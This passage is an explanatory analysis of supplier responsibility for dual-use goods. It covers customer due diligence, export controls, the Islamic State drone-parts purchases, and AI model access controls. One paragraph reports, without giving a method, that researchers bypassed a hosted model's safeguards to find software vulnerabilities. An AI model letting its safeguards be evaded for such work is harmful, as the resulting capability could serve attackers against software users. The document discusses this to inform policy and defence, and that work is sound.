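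A seller that stays in the trade while the others leave also takes the orders they gave up and undoes part of what they achieved. Glover discusses a similar unfairness, in which one person stops pushing a stalled car and the others have to push harder. By contrast, a citizen who stays home on election day does not make voting harder for anyone else. *Making No Difference* (2021), Pomona College's lecture notes on Glover's paper, adds that people who care about fairness may object to someone not doing his part even when it burdens nobody.

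The 10% figure is a simplification. Todd's 2012 thesis, *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, argues that replacements come in chains, because whoever takes the job I turn down leaves another job empty, and so on. Similarly, if a rival fills the refused order from scarce stock, one of the rival's other customers goes without, and the effect of the refusal depends on whether that customer was a weapon builder or a robotics class.

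The example also assumes that the supplier refuses only orders bound for weapons. If only 20 of the 100 refused orders were diversions, the supplier would stop 2 diversions and 8 lawful orders. The true ratio is probably worse, because a weapon builder will look harder for another seller than a student will. Because refused buyers can easily find another seller, the supplier has reason to investigate a suspicious order before refusing it, and to share what it learns with other sellers where the law allows.

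Some critics think counting orders is the wrong way to judge what a supplier owes. The philosopher James Christensen argues in *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes* that an arms sale can wrong a regime's victims even if it makes no practical difference, because they can reasonably take it to mean that their interests do not count. He adds that one state's sale may replace another's, but offers accumulate, since ten states can all offer the same weapons and each offer is a further insult. His argument applies to a component supplier that keeps filling orders after it learns where they go, but it has little force against a company that sold camera drones to a shop in Dubai.

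Others would refuse simply to avoid being the one who did it. Glover calls this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's remark that lies may come into the world, but not through him. He admires people who live by it but rejects it, because when refusing makes matters worse, other people suffer so that the refuser can avoid taking part.

### Three relations to harm

Companies and governments usually discuss these duties using the terms of the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011). The principles apply to businesses of every size, though they create no new obligations in international law. They set different expectations for a company that causes harm, one that contributes to it, and one whose products are directly linked to it through a business relationship. *Practical Meaning of Involvement* (2017), a discussion draft by the law firm Debevoise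 and the consultancy Enodo, explains that a company that is only directly linked to a harm does not have to remedy it.

| Relation | Example | What the company should do | Must it repair the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causing | A drone maker injures a bystander in a careless test flight | Stop or prevent the harm | Yes |
| Contributing | A distributor relabels modules for a factory that makes missiles for attacks on civilians | Stop contributing and use its leverage to reduce the harm that remains | Yes, in proportion to its contribution |
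| Directly linked | A reseller passes a maker's modules to that factory without the maker's help | Use its leverage, try to gain more, and consider ending the relationship | No |

Most component makers will say that they are at most directly linked to the harm. Whether they are only linked to it or contribute to it decides whether they owe the victims anything. Under the principles, a company's activities include its omissions, so a company can contribute by failing to act, but there is no rule for how serious the failure has to be. The most natural reading is that a maker contributes when it has good evidence that a particular distributor supplies a weapon factory and keeps supplying that distributor on the same terms.

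Leverage is the ability to change the wrongful practices of whoever causes the harm. A chip maker has no leverage over a Russian missile factory, but it does over its distributors, which depend on it for stock, discounts and technical support. The distributors have some leverage over the resellers they supply. In a long supply chain, each company can usually put pressure only on the next one, and the pressure weakens with every sale.

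A company with too little leverage should try to gain more, for example by offering incentives or working with other companies. A distributor is more likely to hand over resale records if every large chip maker demands them. If that fails, the company should consider ending the relationship, after weighing whether doing so would itself harm people's rights. The principles make some allowance for a relationship that is crucial to the business because it provides something essential that has no reasonable alternative. But the worse the abuse, the sooner the company needs to see improvement. As long as it stays, it should be able to show what it is doing about the harm and accept the reputational, financial and legal consequences.

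John Ruggie, who led the work on the principles, set out the same sequence in a letter about supply chains. Ruggie (2016) wrote that ending the relationship "must be an option", particularly when the abuse is severe and there is no progress within a reasonable time.

A maker with thousands of customers cannot examine them all. The principles allow it to start where the risk to people is greatest, judging by the customer's circumstances and the product. A maker of computing modules would look first at distributors in the countries through which earlier modules reached Russia.

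### Due diligence on customers

Due diligence is a company's continuing work to find, prevent and answer for harm connected with its business. Companies first applied it to their suppliers, such as mines and garment factories. Applying it to customers is more recent and less settled.

International guidance on responsible business now covers a company's customers. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 countries, publishes guidelines for multinational companies that governments endorse but that do not bind companies by themselves. According to *Human rights due diligence in the global defence industry* (Verbrugge, Verbruggen and Merket, 2025), the OECD expects a company to write responsible conduct into its policies, identify harms, act to prevent or reduce them, track and report the results, and help to repair damage. The OECD and the UN expect this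 along the whole value chain, including the sale and use of products, and expect more when the chain reaches into war zones. The 2023 revision of the OECD guidelines counts the businesses that buy, license or use a company's products among that company's business relationships.

Lizarazo-Rodriguez and Falhbusch (2024) argue in *Due diligence and corporate accountability in the arms value chain*, which also covers dual-use goods, that a state's decision to license an export does not release the company from its own responsibility for how customers use or divert the goods. Arms companies have often assumed that government controls were enough. The two also hold that companies do not have to answer for the state's failures. A supplier can therefore rely on a licence as evidence that the government saw no bar to the export, but not as a reason to ignore what it later learns about the buyer.

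EU law requires much less. *Directive (EU) 2024/1760 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) requires very large companies to carry out due diligence on human rights and the environment. The EU cut it back in February 2026, and it now covers EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and a worldwide turnover above €1.5 billion. The earlier thresholds were 1,000 employees and €450 million, according to the law firm Noerr's summary, *CSDDD Amending Directive published in the Official Journal*. Non-EU companies are covered if their EU turnover exceeds €1.5 billion. Member states have until 26 July 2028 to write the rules into national law, and companies must follow them from 26 July 2029, according to the professional body Accountancy Europe (2026).

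Even for the largest companies, the directive's coverage on the sales side is limited to business partners that distribute, transport or store a product for the company or on its behalf, and does not extend to customers. A chip maker would have to consider how its warehouse contractor treats workers, but not what a buyer builds with the chips. A reseller that buys chips and sells them on its own account probably falls outside the directive too. The directive also excludes the distribution of export-controlled goods once a government has authorised the export, so it covers the goods that governments consider most sensitive less fully than ordinary ones.

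This gap predates the 2026 cuts, which reduced the number of companies the directive covers. The 2024 text did not require any company to examine how customers used its products. While the EU was negotiating that text, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BHRRC calls for the CSDDD to cover downstream impacts of technology* pressed unsuccessfully for it to include the whole value chain.

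European suppliers still have to check customers under other laws, mainly sanctions and export laws. Foundation Max van der Stoel's *Drones, sanctions and responsibility*, a Dutch essay on chips found in Russian drones, notes that the European Commission urges exporters to research their customers and take extra care with sensitive goods and high-risk countries. It criticizes many companies for doing only what the law requires. A supplier therefore owes more under the moral argument and the OECD guidelines than under the due diligence directive, and sanctions law is the more likely source of a penalty.

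### Five suppliers under the same test

A maker of standard bolts contributes very little to a weapon. It can foresee that some of its bolts will end up in one, but no reasonable precaution would make a difference. Bolts carry no serial numbers, and every hardware shop stocks them, so a refused buyer could get them elsewhere within an afternoon. The argument therefore fails at premise 3, and the maker owes little beyond obeying sanctions and keeping normal records. That changes if a customer sends drawings for a special bolt that fits only a missile's fin. The maker then knows what it is making, and the buyer may have trouble finding anyone else to make it.

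A chip maker that has received repeated warnings is in a very different position. Its processor does something specific for the weapon, and few factories could make a substitute. After the first credible report, it can no longer claim it did not foresee the problem. After several reports, it should be able to say which distributor received each recovered module and what action it took against that distributor. The Dutch essay stresses that some of the chips in Russian drones were made recently, so a maker cannot attribute every recovered chip to old stock.

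Finding more of a maker's modules in weapons does not prove that the maker failed in its duty, because smugglers can defeat reasonable precautions. The maker has met its duty if it traces the modules, questions the distributors and stops supplying those that will not answer, even if some modules still get through. Nobody has asked it to track products after sale, so repeating after each find that it cannot do so does not meet the duty. If it keeps supplying a distributor that its own records implicate, it is contributing to the harm, not just directly linked to it, and it owes something to the people the weapons hurt.

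A volunteer who writes open-source flight software may contribute more than the chip maker, because the program flies the drone, and can foresee military use just as well. But the volunteer has no customers to question or orders to refuse. Deleting the code would inconvenience lawful users and leave existing copies in use. The UN principles also fit this case poorly, because they address businesses, and a volunteer has no business relationship with a stranger who downloads a file. The volunteer still controls his own future conduct, and can decline to add a bomb-release function or to help a user whose questions make it plain that he is building a weapon to attack civilians.

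A company that publishes a model's weights has just as little control over how they are used afterwards, but it usually has the money and staff to examine the dangers beforehand. What it owes therefore depends mostly on its decision to publish, including the marginal risk, which is the risk the release adds beyond that of tools people already have.

A company that hosts a model owes more than the other four suppliers. A chip maker acts once, at the sale, whereas a host helps again with every answer. That weakens the appeal to the user's free choice, because the host is still assisting while the user carries out the plan. The host can also act against one account without affecting the rest, so many precautions are a small burden by the standard of premise 3. They still have drawbacks, since reading users' requests intrudes on their privacy, and a filter that blocks attack code will also turn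 away people who test networks for a living. A user who loses an account may move to another host or to open weights, but this excuse has the same weakness here as it had for the seller of parts.

The host's duty is smaller when another company stands between it and the user. Reed and colleagues suggest dividing responsibility along an AI supply chain by what each company contributes, knows, controls and could prevent, while the regulated business that uses the AI keeps the main responsibility. On that approach, a host that sees only anonymous requests from a customer's application can leave identifying the users to the customer. It should still act on requests that are dangerous regardless of who sent them, and press the customer to deal with the account behind them. If the model runs on a customer's own computers, as Anthropic says its model does in the Pentagon's classified systems, the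 host must fulfil most of its duty before delivery.

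## Checking the customer before the sale

After shipping a motor or a computing module, a supplier can rarely see how the buyer uses it or get it back, so the supplier's best chance to keep the part out of a weapon comes before the sale. In a know-your-customer check, the supplier tries to find out who the buyer is and what they want the component for.

### How a check works

Suppose a maker of computing modules gets an email from a Dubai trading company it has never heard of, asking for 200 modules at $249 each.

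The maker first establishes who the buyer is. It asks for the company's registration number, address, directors and owners, and compares the answers with the public company register. If another company owns the buyer, the maker looks up that company too, and so on until it finds who is in control. Some export rules depend on the owner's home country rather than the buyer's location.

The maker then checks these names against government lists of people and companies that it may not supply, or may supply only with a licence. In the United States, the Commerce, Treasury and State departments each keep lists, and a free online tool searches them together. The Commerce Department's lists come from its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US controls on dual-use exports.

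A name match is only a reason to look closer. The US Treasury, for example, appears to have confused two men with their relatives in the Turkish phone trade. Conflict Armament Research found that the Treasury's entry for one of them omitted the last digit of his identity number and gave his cousin's birthday as an alternative date of birth. The Treasury also listed the wrong man's company instead of the phone shop. Finding no match proves even less, because a trader can register a new company faster than a government can list it.

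Next, the maker asks who will use the modules, where, and for what. A useful answer is specific enough to check. The maker can't check "industrial purposes", but if the buyer names a date-packing plant that wants cameras to sort fruit, the maker can telephone the plant. Many sellers also ask for a signed statement of end use. A smuggler will sign a false one, but signing commits him to a story that the seller can test.

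The maker then looks for red flags, which are signs in an order that suggest diversion and call for more questions. BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, the US government's guidance for exporters, lists several. One is a product that doesn't suit the buyer's business, such as sophisticated equipment for a small bakery. Other flags include a customer who won't discuss the end use, offers cash for something buyers normally finance, turns down routine installation and training, or gives a freight company as the final destination. BIS has since added flags for particular goods. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* counts eight new ones in an earlier rule on chips.

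A red flag can have an innocent explanation, so the maker asks for one. Suppose the Dubai company says it is buying for a technical college, and the college confirms that it ordered 30 modules. The other 170 are still unexplained. The maker could supply the 30 and hold the rest until the buyer names the other customers. If the buyer can't or won't, the maker should refuse, or put the facts to the government and wait. If the buyer's answers show that the use requires a licence, the maker applies for one and leaves the decision to officials. Whatever it decides, the maker should keep a record of the questions and answers, because investigators may ask for them years later.

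### What the law counts as knowing

Sellers can export most general-purpose parts to most countries without a licence. But what a seller knows about the buyer's plans can make an otherwise lawful sale illegal, so the definition of "knowing" matters a great deal.

US export rules define knowledge broadly. According to the text that MassPoint, an American law firm, quotes in a commentary on BIS guidance, knowledge includes certainty or near certainty about a fact, but also "awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". Officials can infer that awareness when a person consciously disregards facts he has or deliberately avoids learning them. A sales manager has knowledge if he reads "for the missile project" in an email and deletes it, or if he suspects such a use and tells his staff to stop asking customers about their projects.

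Under BIS's guidance, an exporter may accept what the customer says without investigating further if the order shows no red flags and no specific rule requires more. If there is a red flag, the exporter can no longer rely on the customer's word alone. BIS also warns companies not to "self-blind" by cutting off information that would normally reach them, and it treats a policy of doing so as making a violation worse.

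The European Union uses catch-all controls to cover goods that aren't on its control lists. Under Article 4 of its 2021 dual-use regulation, an exporter needs authorisation for an unlisted product if the authorities have told it that the product may be for one of three uses: weapons of mass destruction or the missiles that carry them, a military end use in a country under an arms embargo, or parts for illegally exported military goods. An exporter that is itself aware of such a use must notify the authorities, who decide whether to require authorisation. Member states may extend the duty to exporters that merely have grounds for suspicion. On its face, the basic EU test is narrower than the American one because it is based on awareness, with no explicit provision that avoiding the facts counts.

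Banks see who really pays for a purchase, which sellers often miss. BIS (2024) advised banks to give heavy weight to a customer's presence on its restricted lists, although a listing doesn't by itself bar anyone from having a bank account. MassPoint adds that banks may not rely on a customer's assurances when they have reason to think those assurances are false.

A web shop's database may hold every fact needed to recognise a suspicious customer, even if no employee has ever looked at the orders together. A prosecutor might struggle to show that the shop knew the customer was suspicious. The shop has a much weaker excuse if it is judged morally, by what a careful company could easily have found out.

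### Twelve orders in one day

On 24 March 2015, a customer ordered $1,376.09 worth of drone parts from a North American company for delivery to Şanlıurfa, a city in southern Turkey. The customer repeated the order 11 times that day, sometimes under different names, bringing the total to a little over $16,500.

The customer was Siful Haque Sujan, a Bangladeshi businessman who had run a group of technology companies in Cardiff under the name IBACS. One sold electronic tills to restaurants and shops. By then, according to the FBI, Sujan had moved to Raqqa in Syria and was working on computers and weapons for Islamic State. *The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler, 2018), a study for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, reconstructs his purchases from exhibits in an American terrorism trial. Between October 2014 and August 2015, Sujan and his brother bought drone parts, rocket parts and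 counter-surveillance equipment from at least nine companies in the United States and Canada, usually through PayPal.

The first three rows of this table concern the orders of 24 March, and the others concern different sellers.

| What the seller could see | Why it was a red flag | What the seller could have asked |
|---|---|---|
| Drone parts going to Şanlıurfa | The city is about an hour's drive from a border town that Islamic State then held | Who will fly the drones, where, and for what? |
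| Twelve identical orders in one day | Someone who needs twelve sets normally orders twelve sets, and splitting the order hides its size | How many do you need in total, and what are you building? |
| Several names, one destination | One buyer may be posing as several | Who is the buyer, and how do the others know him? |
| A restaurant-till company buying a small jet engine, December 2014 | The product had nothing to do with the business | Who is the engine for? |
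| Ten detectors for hidden trackers, for an address that didn't match the PayPal account, March 2015 | The person paying and the person receiving the goods might be unconnected | Will you take delivery at the account's address? |
| $18,000 of motorised camera mounts for a Cardiff company, paid for from Istanbul, May 2015 | The money came from an unexpected country | Who is paying, and why? |
| An enquiry a month later about 20 to 50 more mounts and a thermal camera | A recent customer suddenly wanted far more | What system are these for, and who ordered it? |

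The details about the German jet-engine seller come from Conflict Armament Research. The organisation also traced the $18,000 to a company that later operated as a luxury car-hire firm, but found no evidence that the company knew what it was paying for.

Asking the buyer questions by email would probably not have been enough, because Sujan and his associates invented employees with names like "Brian Vincer" and "Peter Nix" to discuss technical and business matters with suppliers. Questions help mainly when the seller can check the answers with someone the buyer doesn't control, such as the landlord of the business address or the customer the buyer says he is buying for.

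The company that received the order for ten detectors required delivery to the address on the PayPal account, which was the IBACS office in Britain, and cancelled the order. This rule worked without anyone there having to suspect terrorism, but it would not have stopped a buyer willing to forward the goods from a British address. In January 2015, the network had two antennas delivered to Cardiff and sent them on to Şanlıurfa by courier a few days later.

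Rassler considers the purchases surprising and concerning, but writes that they appear to have been legal. The pattern also looks more obvious in hindsight than it was at the time. Conflict Armament Research stresses that no single red flag in its cases would have been conclusive, although several together justified more questions. But the seller of 24 March faced several red flags at once. It could have noticed twelve identical orders for one city without any intelligence about Islamic State, and the group's capture of territory across the border had been in the news for months.

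Other people did notice. Turkish authorities held a shipment of ten rocket flight computers in the summer of 2015 and returned it to the seller. Sujan's front company also hired suppliers to build a camera system for tracking aircraft, and some of them became suspicious and ended their contracts early. The company had told them first that the system was for weather balloons, then for watching crop-spraying planes over farmland.

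Each seller saw only its own orders, so none could know that others were also sending drone and rocket parts to Şanlıurfa. Conflict Armament Research doubts that sharing information among large manufacturers would have exposed the family networks that acquired chemicals for Islamic State, because only local distributors could see those networks. But several foreign electronics suppliers had dealt directly with Sujan's companies and had the address of the same small phone shop in their shipping records. A shared warning about that address could have alerted the other suppliers.

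### What it costs to screen every order

Checking a suspicious order is fairly easy, but finding the right orders to check is harder because diverters are rare. Suppose a distributor handles 100,000 orders a year, 20 of them from buyers who will divert the goods. Its software flags 80% of those 20 orders and 2% of the rest.

| | Diverters | Honest buyers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | about 2,000 | about 2,016 |
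| Not flagged | 4 | about 97,980 | about 97,984 |
| All orders | 20 | 99,980 | 100,000 |

Only about 1 in 126 flagged orders is a real diversion. A distributor that refused every flagged order would turn away 2,000 honest customers to stop 16 diverters, and 4 more would still get through. Making the software sensitive enough to catch all 20 would raise the share of flagged orders that are real diversions only to 1 in 101, while halving the false alarms would raise it to about 1 in 63.

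Looking for combinations of flags helps even more. Before screening, the odds that an order is a diversion are about 1 to 5,000. A flag that appears on 80% of diverters' orders and 2% of honest ones is 40 times as common among diverters, so it raises the odds to about 1 to 125. A second, equally strong and independent flag would raise them to about 1 to 3, or 1 order in 4. Real flags overlap, since a new business is also likely to have little money and an odd address, so the true improvement is smaller. Even so, a supplier who would only ask a question about one unusual address has good reason to phone the customer before shipping anything if that address comes with twelve identical orders and several names.

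Now suppose an employee spends half an hour reviewing each flagged order, at a cost of $25. The reviews cost about $50,400 a year, or $3,150 for each diverter found. Spread over all orders, that is 50 cents each. If the typical order is $40 of drone motors with $4 of profit, the reviews take about an eighth of the profit. A seller whose typical order is a $250,000 server could spend $500 checking each customer and lose only 0.2% of the price.

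Sellers of cheap parts therefore need rules that a computer can apply to every order at almost no cost, and should have staff review only the few orders that break more than one rule. The most useful rule may be to total orders by delivery address before judging their size. A seller that reviewed only orders above $5,000 would have passed each of Sujan's twelve, but one that checked the daily total for each address would have caught them. Sellers of expensive equipment can afford to check each buyer's owners, premises and finances. They may also get orders from diverters more often, because smugglers like goods with a large markup. If 20 orders in 1,000 were diversions, about 45% of the orders flagged by the same software would be diversions.

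Price is a poor guide to danger. A $249 module can help guide a missile, but individual checks are hardest to afford for products this cheap. The module's maker may sell millions of them, but unlike the web shop, it sells through a limited number of distributors. Checking customers costs it less because it has fewer of them.

### Chip buyers and their customers

The chips that train large AI models are expensive enough to justify thorough checks, and American rules increasingly require sellers to check more than the company that places the order. The Jetson Orin modules found in Russian weapons are far too slow to fall under these rules, although separate sanctions ban their export to Russia.

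Since November 2023, US rules have required a licence to supply advanced chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule applies wherever the buyer is located. In May 2025, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system issued at the end of the Biden administration. This made it unclear whether the 2023 requirement still applied. Quartz (2026) reported questions about whether Chinese AI companies had since used subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia to buy Nvidia's best chips without licences. On 31 May 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed that the requirement still applied, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains.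 A seller checking a Malaysian buyer therefore needs to find out where the buyer and its ultimate parent are headquartered, as well as where the buyer is registered.

Sellers can also apply for permission to export some chips to China. In January 2026, BIS began judging applications for chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, after previously refusing nearly all of them. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* notes that applicants must meet strict conditions, including customer checks and safeguards against remote use by others.

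An ordinary exporter may believe its customer until something looks wrong, but factories that make chips to other companies' designs face a stricter test. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out checks for these factories and for the firms that package chips. They must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data-centre chips unless the designer has official approval or they can rebut the presumption in one of the permitted ways.

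None of this stopped Chinese companies from renting computing power abroad. A data centre in Singapore could buy chips lawfully and let a customer in Shanghai use them over the internet. In November 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extended the licence requirement to these arrangements. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows, in the broad sense above, that the chips are for a data centre that will supply significant computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another embargoed country.

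Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's peak speed by the bit length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, scores roughly 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers.

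The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. It exempts companies with American headquarters or parents, provided the seller reports the sales. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence to continue serving them.

A chip seller has to ask a data centre about its tenants, and the data centre has to ask each large tenant who owns it. BIS expects both to do "robust due diligence" on direct and indirect ownership. The seller is responsible for what it knew at the time of the sale. If the data centre later takes on a large Chinese customer, the data centre itself needs the licence.

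Determined customers can still get around these checks. A Chinese firm could rent through a newly registered company with a nominee owner, or rent from several unconnected data centres and stay below the threshold at each, much as Sujan split his drone order into twelve. Splitting is less useful for computing than for motors, because training a large model works best on chips with fast links between them. But splitting would be much less of a problem for a company that only wants to run many copies of a finished model.

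The check is also almost entirely about ownership. BIS justifies the rule by citing the danger that rented chips could be used to train models for weapons development or cyber-espionage, but it applies equally to a Chinese hospital group and a Chinese missile laboratory if both rent enough computing power. A seller that fully complies will know where its customer's owners are, but perhaps very little about what the customer does.

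### Identity checks for hosted models

A person can usually open an account for a hosted AI model with an email address, and perhaps a phone number and a payment card. The supplier can use these details to bill the user and close the account, but not to establish who the user is or reliably determine their nationality.

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for general use, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was for a few trusted partners working on computer security. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals. Fortune (2026) reported that this included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen staff. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes the order as a licence requirement for exports to any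 foreign person. In effect, the order treated letting someone use a model as an export, even though the model never left the supplier's computers.

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", as it wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). So it shut off both models for everyone, including the Americans whom the order didn't cover. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and general access to Fable 5 returned the next day.

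If Anthropic had already held passport details for all its users, it could have kept serving Americans. But sorting users by nationality probably wouldn't have reduced the danger much. The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. An American criminal could use the same method, and nearly all the foreigners who lost access had no interest in it. Anthropic also found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the order gave no details of the security concern. A government worried about foreign intelligence services might reply that it had to act before it could sort harmless users from dangerous ones, and that it could restore access later, as it did.

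After the episode, other developers may suddenly need to know their users' nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls related to nationality. A developer could ask all users for a passport, but that would mean collecting documents from a vast number of people in case a government someday asked for them.

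Vetted access is a more selective approach, in which the supplier gives its riskiest model only to organisations it has examined individually. Access to Mythos 5 worked this way from the start. On 26 June, the government allowed a set of American organisations to use the model again, several days before lifting the general controls. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first. A supplier with a few hundred partners can check each one, as the seller of a $250,000 server does with its customers.

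Even after vetting an organisation, a supplier will serve anyone who has the organisation's password. Vetting also favours big, well-known institutions. A two-person firm that protects hospitals from hackers may need the stronger model as much as a bank does, but will find it harder to show that it should have access. A supplier that vets customers should publish its requirements and accept evidence that a small firm can produce, such as past vulnerability reports or client references.

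Suppliers of open weights and flight software can do very little to check their customers. Some developers ask people to fill in a form before downloading, which may discourage careless people, but those who get a copy from someone else never see the form.

### Front companies, privacy and honest small buyers

The most practical objection to customer checks is that serious weapon builders know how to pass them. Sujan's network learned quickly, and in July 2015 it registered a new British company, Advance Technology Global, with invented directors. The company's website offered drone surveillance, rockets, oil and gas machinery, and equipment for making food, so an order for rocket parts no longer looked out of place. The British company register did not require new directors to verify their identities until November 2025.

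The disguise was more plausible than a till company buying a jet engine, but a seller who looked the company up when it ordered ten rocket altimeters on 30 July would have found that it was less than a month old and shared an address with a business that sold tills. Checks make diversion harder, though rarely impossible, because the buyer has to set up companies, wait for them to age, recruit people to answer the phone, and risk exposure with each new lie. This deters some buyers and gives investigators a trail for others. A check that only requires the buyer to tick a box does neither, and plaintiffs suing American chip companies allege that the companies' checks were of this kind.

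Resellers are a bigger problem because they can pass every check honestly. The Dubai company that sold quadcopters to walk-in customers was a real business with a shop. A check would have identified the company as the maker's customer, but not the people who would fly the drones. The maker could have learned more by asking what records the shop kept of its customers.

Privacy is a stronger objection to identity checks for AI models than for parts. A parts seller needs a delivery address anyway, but a person can use a hosted model without giving a name, and may have good reasons to, such as asking about an illness or about leaving a violent partner. Stored passport copies also attract thieves. Users resent even modest demands for data. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 to investigate attempts to defeat its safeguards, and says that this "carries real costs for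 us with customers". Demanding a passport from everybody takes away a lot of customers' privacy and adds little safety, because a passport doesn't reveal what its holder intends. Suppliers can limit the intrusion by asking for identity only from people who want the most dangerous functions, and by using an outside service that confirms a fact such as age or nationality without handing over the document.

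Checks also burden some honest buyers more than others. A new business, an unusual address and a payment from a relative abroad are red flags, but they are also common among students, start-ups and refugees. In the screening example, 2% of honest buyers set off a false alarm, but these alarms may not be spread evenly. Suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 orders come from towns near a war, and those orders account for 1,500 of the 2,000 false alarms. An honest buyer in one of those towns then has a 30% chance of setting off an alarm, compared with about 0.5% for honest buyers elsewhere. If the seller refuses all flagged orders, whole towns may lose access to ordinary goods such as farm drones and computer boards.

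The remedy is for the seller to ask questions before refusing a sale, tell the buyer what evidence would help, and have a person read the reply. A seller could also let small purchases through without questions, since a student buying one module is unlikely to be supplying a missile factory. But single sales at the Dubai shop seem to have supplied Islamic State with at least one drone. An exemption for single items is safest where the retailer records serial numbers and notices when the same person keeps buying.

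## Limiting use by licence, contract and design

A buyer who passes every check may still resell the component or put it to a use they never mentioned. Suppliers have three tools for limiting what happens after the sale. A contract term is a promise by the buyer, which the supplier can enforce by suing or by refusing further business. A licence is permission to use something in which the supplier still owns rights, such as a copyrighted program. The supplier can withdraw it and sue anyone who continues the use. A design limit is a feature that blocks certain uses, such as software that stops a drone from taking off beside an airport. It works without a court, but only while the supplier keeps it switched on and nobody removes it.

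### Contracts against resale to Russia

Many component makers publish a policy on weapons. The *Code of Conduct* of Holybro, which makes flight controllers, prohibits sales for use in weapons, including military drones, and sales to Russia and several other embargoed countries. After a video from a conflict area raised suspicions that its products were involved, the Chinese drone maker iFlight (2023) said it opposed combat use. In another statement, iFlight said it could not influence how people used its drones once they had left its control. It said it had told its distributors not to sell to customers in conflict zones or to anyone who might modify the drones, and not to service these customers' drones.

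A policy like Holybro's commits only the company that publishes it. An instruction to distributors has more force because the maker can stop supplying those that ignore it. The instruction is strongest when it is a term in the distributor's contract with a stated penalty.

Since March 2024, the EU has required certain new export contracts to bar the buyer from sending the goods on to Russia (European Commission, *"No re-export to Russia" clause*, 2024). The rule covers aviation goods, jet fuel, firearms and "common high priority items", a list of goods that Russia's weapons industry particularly needs. It applies to buyers in every non-EU country except 11 partners, such as the United States and Japan. Exporters should turn away any buyer who refuses the clause, and must tell their national authority as soon as they learn of a breach.

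The Commission's model wording also obliges the buyer to watch for resale to Russia further down the chain and to answer the exporter's questions within two weeks. If the buyer breaks these promises, the exporter may end the contract and claim a penalty. The penalty is a percentage of the contract's value or the price of the goods, whichever is higher, but the wording leaves the percentage blank.

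That percentage affects whether the penalty deters resale. Suppose a German distributor sells 200 computing modules to a trader in Central Asia for €50,000, and the trader can make an extra €60,000 by sending them on to Russia. A penalty of 50% of the sale price would cost him €25,000, so he would still profit even if he were certain to pay it. A 200% penalty would cost €100,000, but it would deter him only if he thought the chance of having to pay was above 60%. Courts in many countries can also reduce a penalty that they find excessive. A trader who needs next year's stock may worry more about losing the contract than about any penalty, but the threat to end the contract would not deter a company set up for a single delivery.

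The clause is also weak because it binds only the company that signed it. If the trader sells to a second trader, who sells to Russia, the German distributor has no contract with the second trader. In 2022 the Commission advised exporters to have their buyers promise to resell only to those who make the same commitment. This extends the promise down the chain, but relies on each reseller to enforce it against customers it may not want to lose.

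Goods still reach Russia through Central Asia despite the required clause. Roschier's *EU adopts 20th Russia sanctions package*, a law firm's summary of the EU's April 2026 measures, reports that Kyrgyzstan's imports of high-priority goods from the EU were about 800% above pre-war levels, and its onward exports to Russia about 1,200% above. These figures don't show how many of the sales included the clause, or how much more would have reached Russia without it. The EU responded by banning exports of computer-controlled machine tools and radios to Kyrgyzstan, according to its diplomatic service, the EEAS.

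It also kept the clause and extended its use. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the same package requires every sale of a tanker to a non-EU country to include a clause prohibiting resale to Russia. Such a clause gives an honest distributor a reason to question its customers, and gives the exporter grounds to drop a dishonest distributor. A ban makes more sense when so much of a country's trade in a product seems to end up in Russia that individual promises no longer offer much assurance.

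### Terms for customers who want armed drones

In 2020 a defence start-up whose main product was a weaponisable drone asked three philosophers to help it write terms of sale and service that would ensure responsible use. The company needed terms that separated acceptable armed uses from unacceptable ones, because a ban on weapons would have been no use to it.

In *Ethical Safeguards for Sales of Weaponizable Technology*, Lechterman, Strawser and Whetham (2025) base their framework on precise principles and objective metrics. It combines just war theory, which concerns when and how it is right to fight, with international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, and philosophical work on responsibility.

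Metrics help because a supplier can hardly enforce a promise to "use the drone responsibly". A contract could instead let the supplier stop servicing the drones once a United Nations inquiry found that the customer had attacked civilians. Both sides could tell whether that condition had been met. Because drones need repairs, spare parts and updates, their supplier would also have much more to withhold than a seller of bare motors.

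Lechterman and his co-authors think parts of the framework would suit other dual-use products. They present it as a proof of concept, and it is not yet known whether such terms change what an army does during a war.

### Flight software that anyone may use

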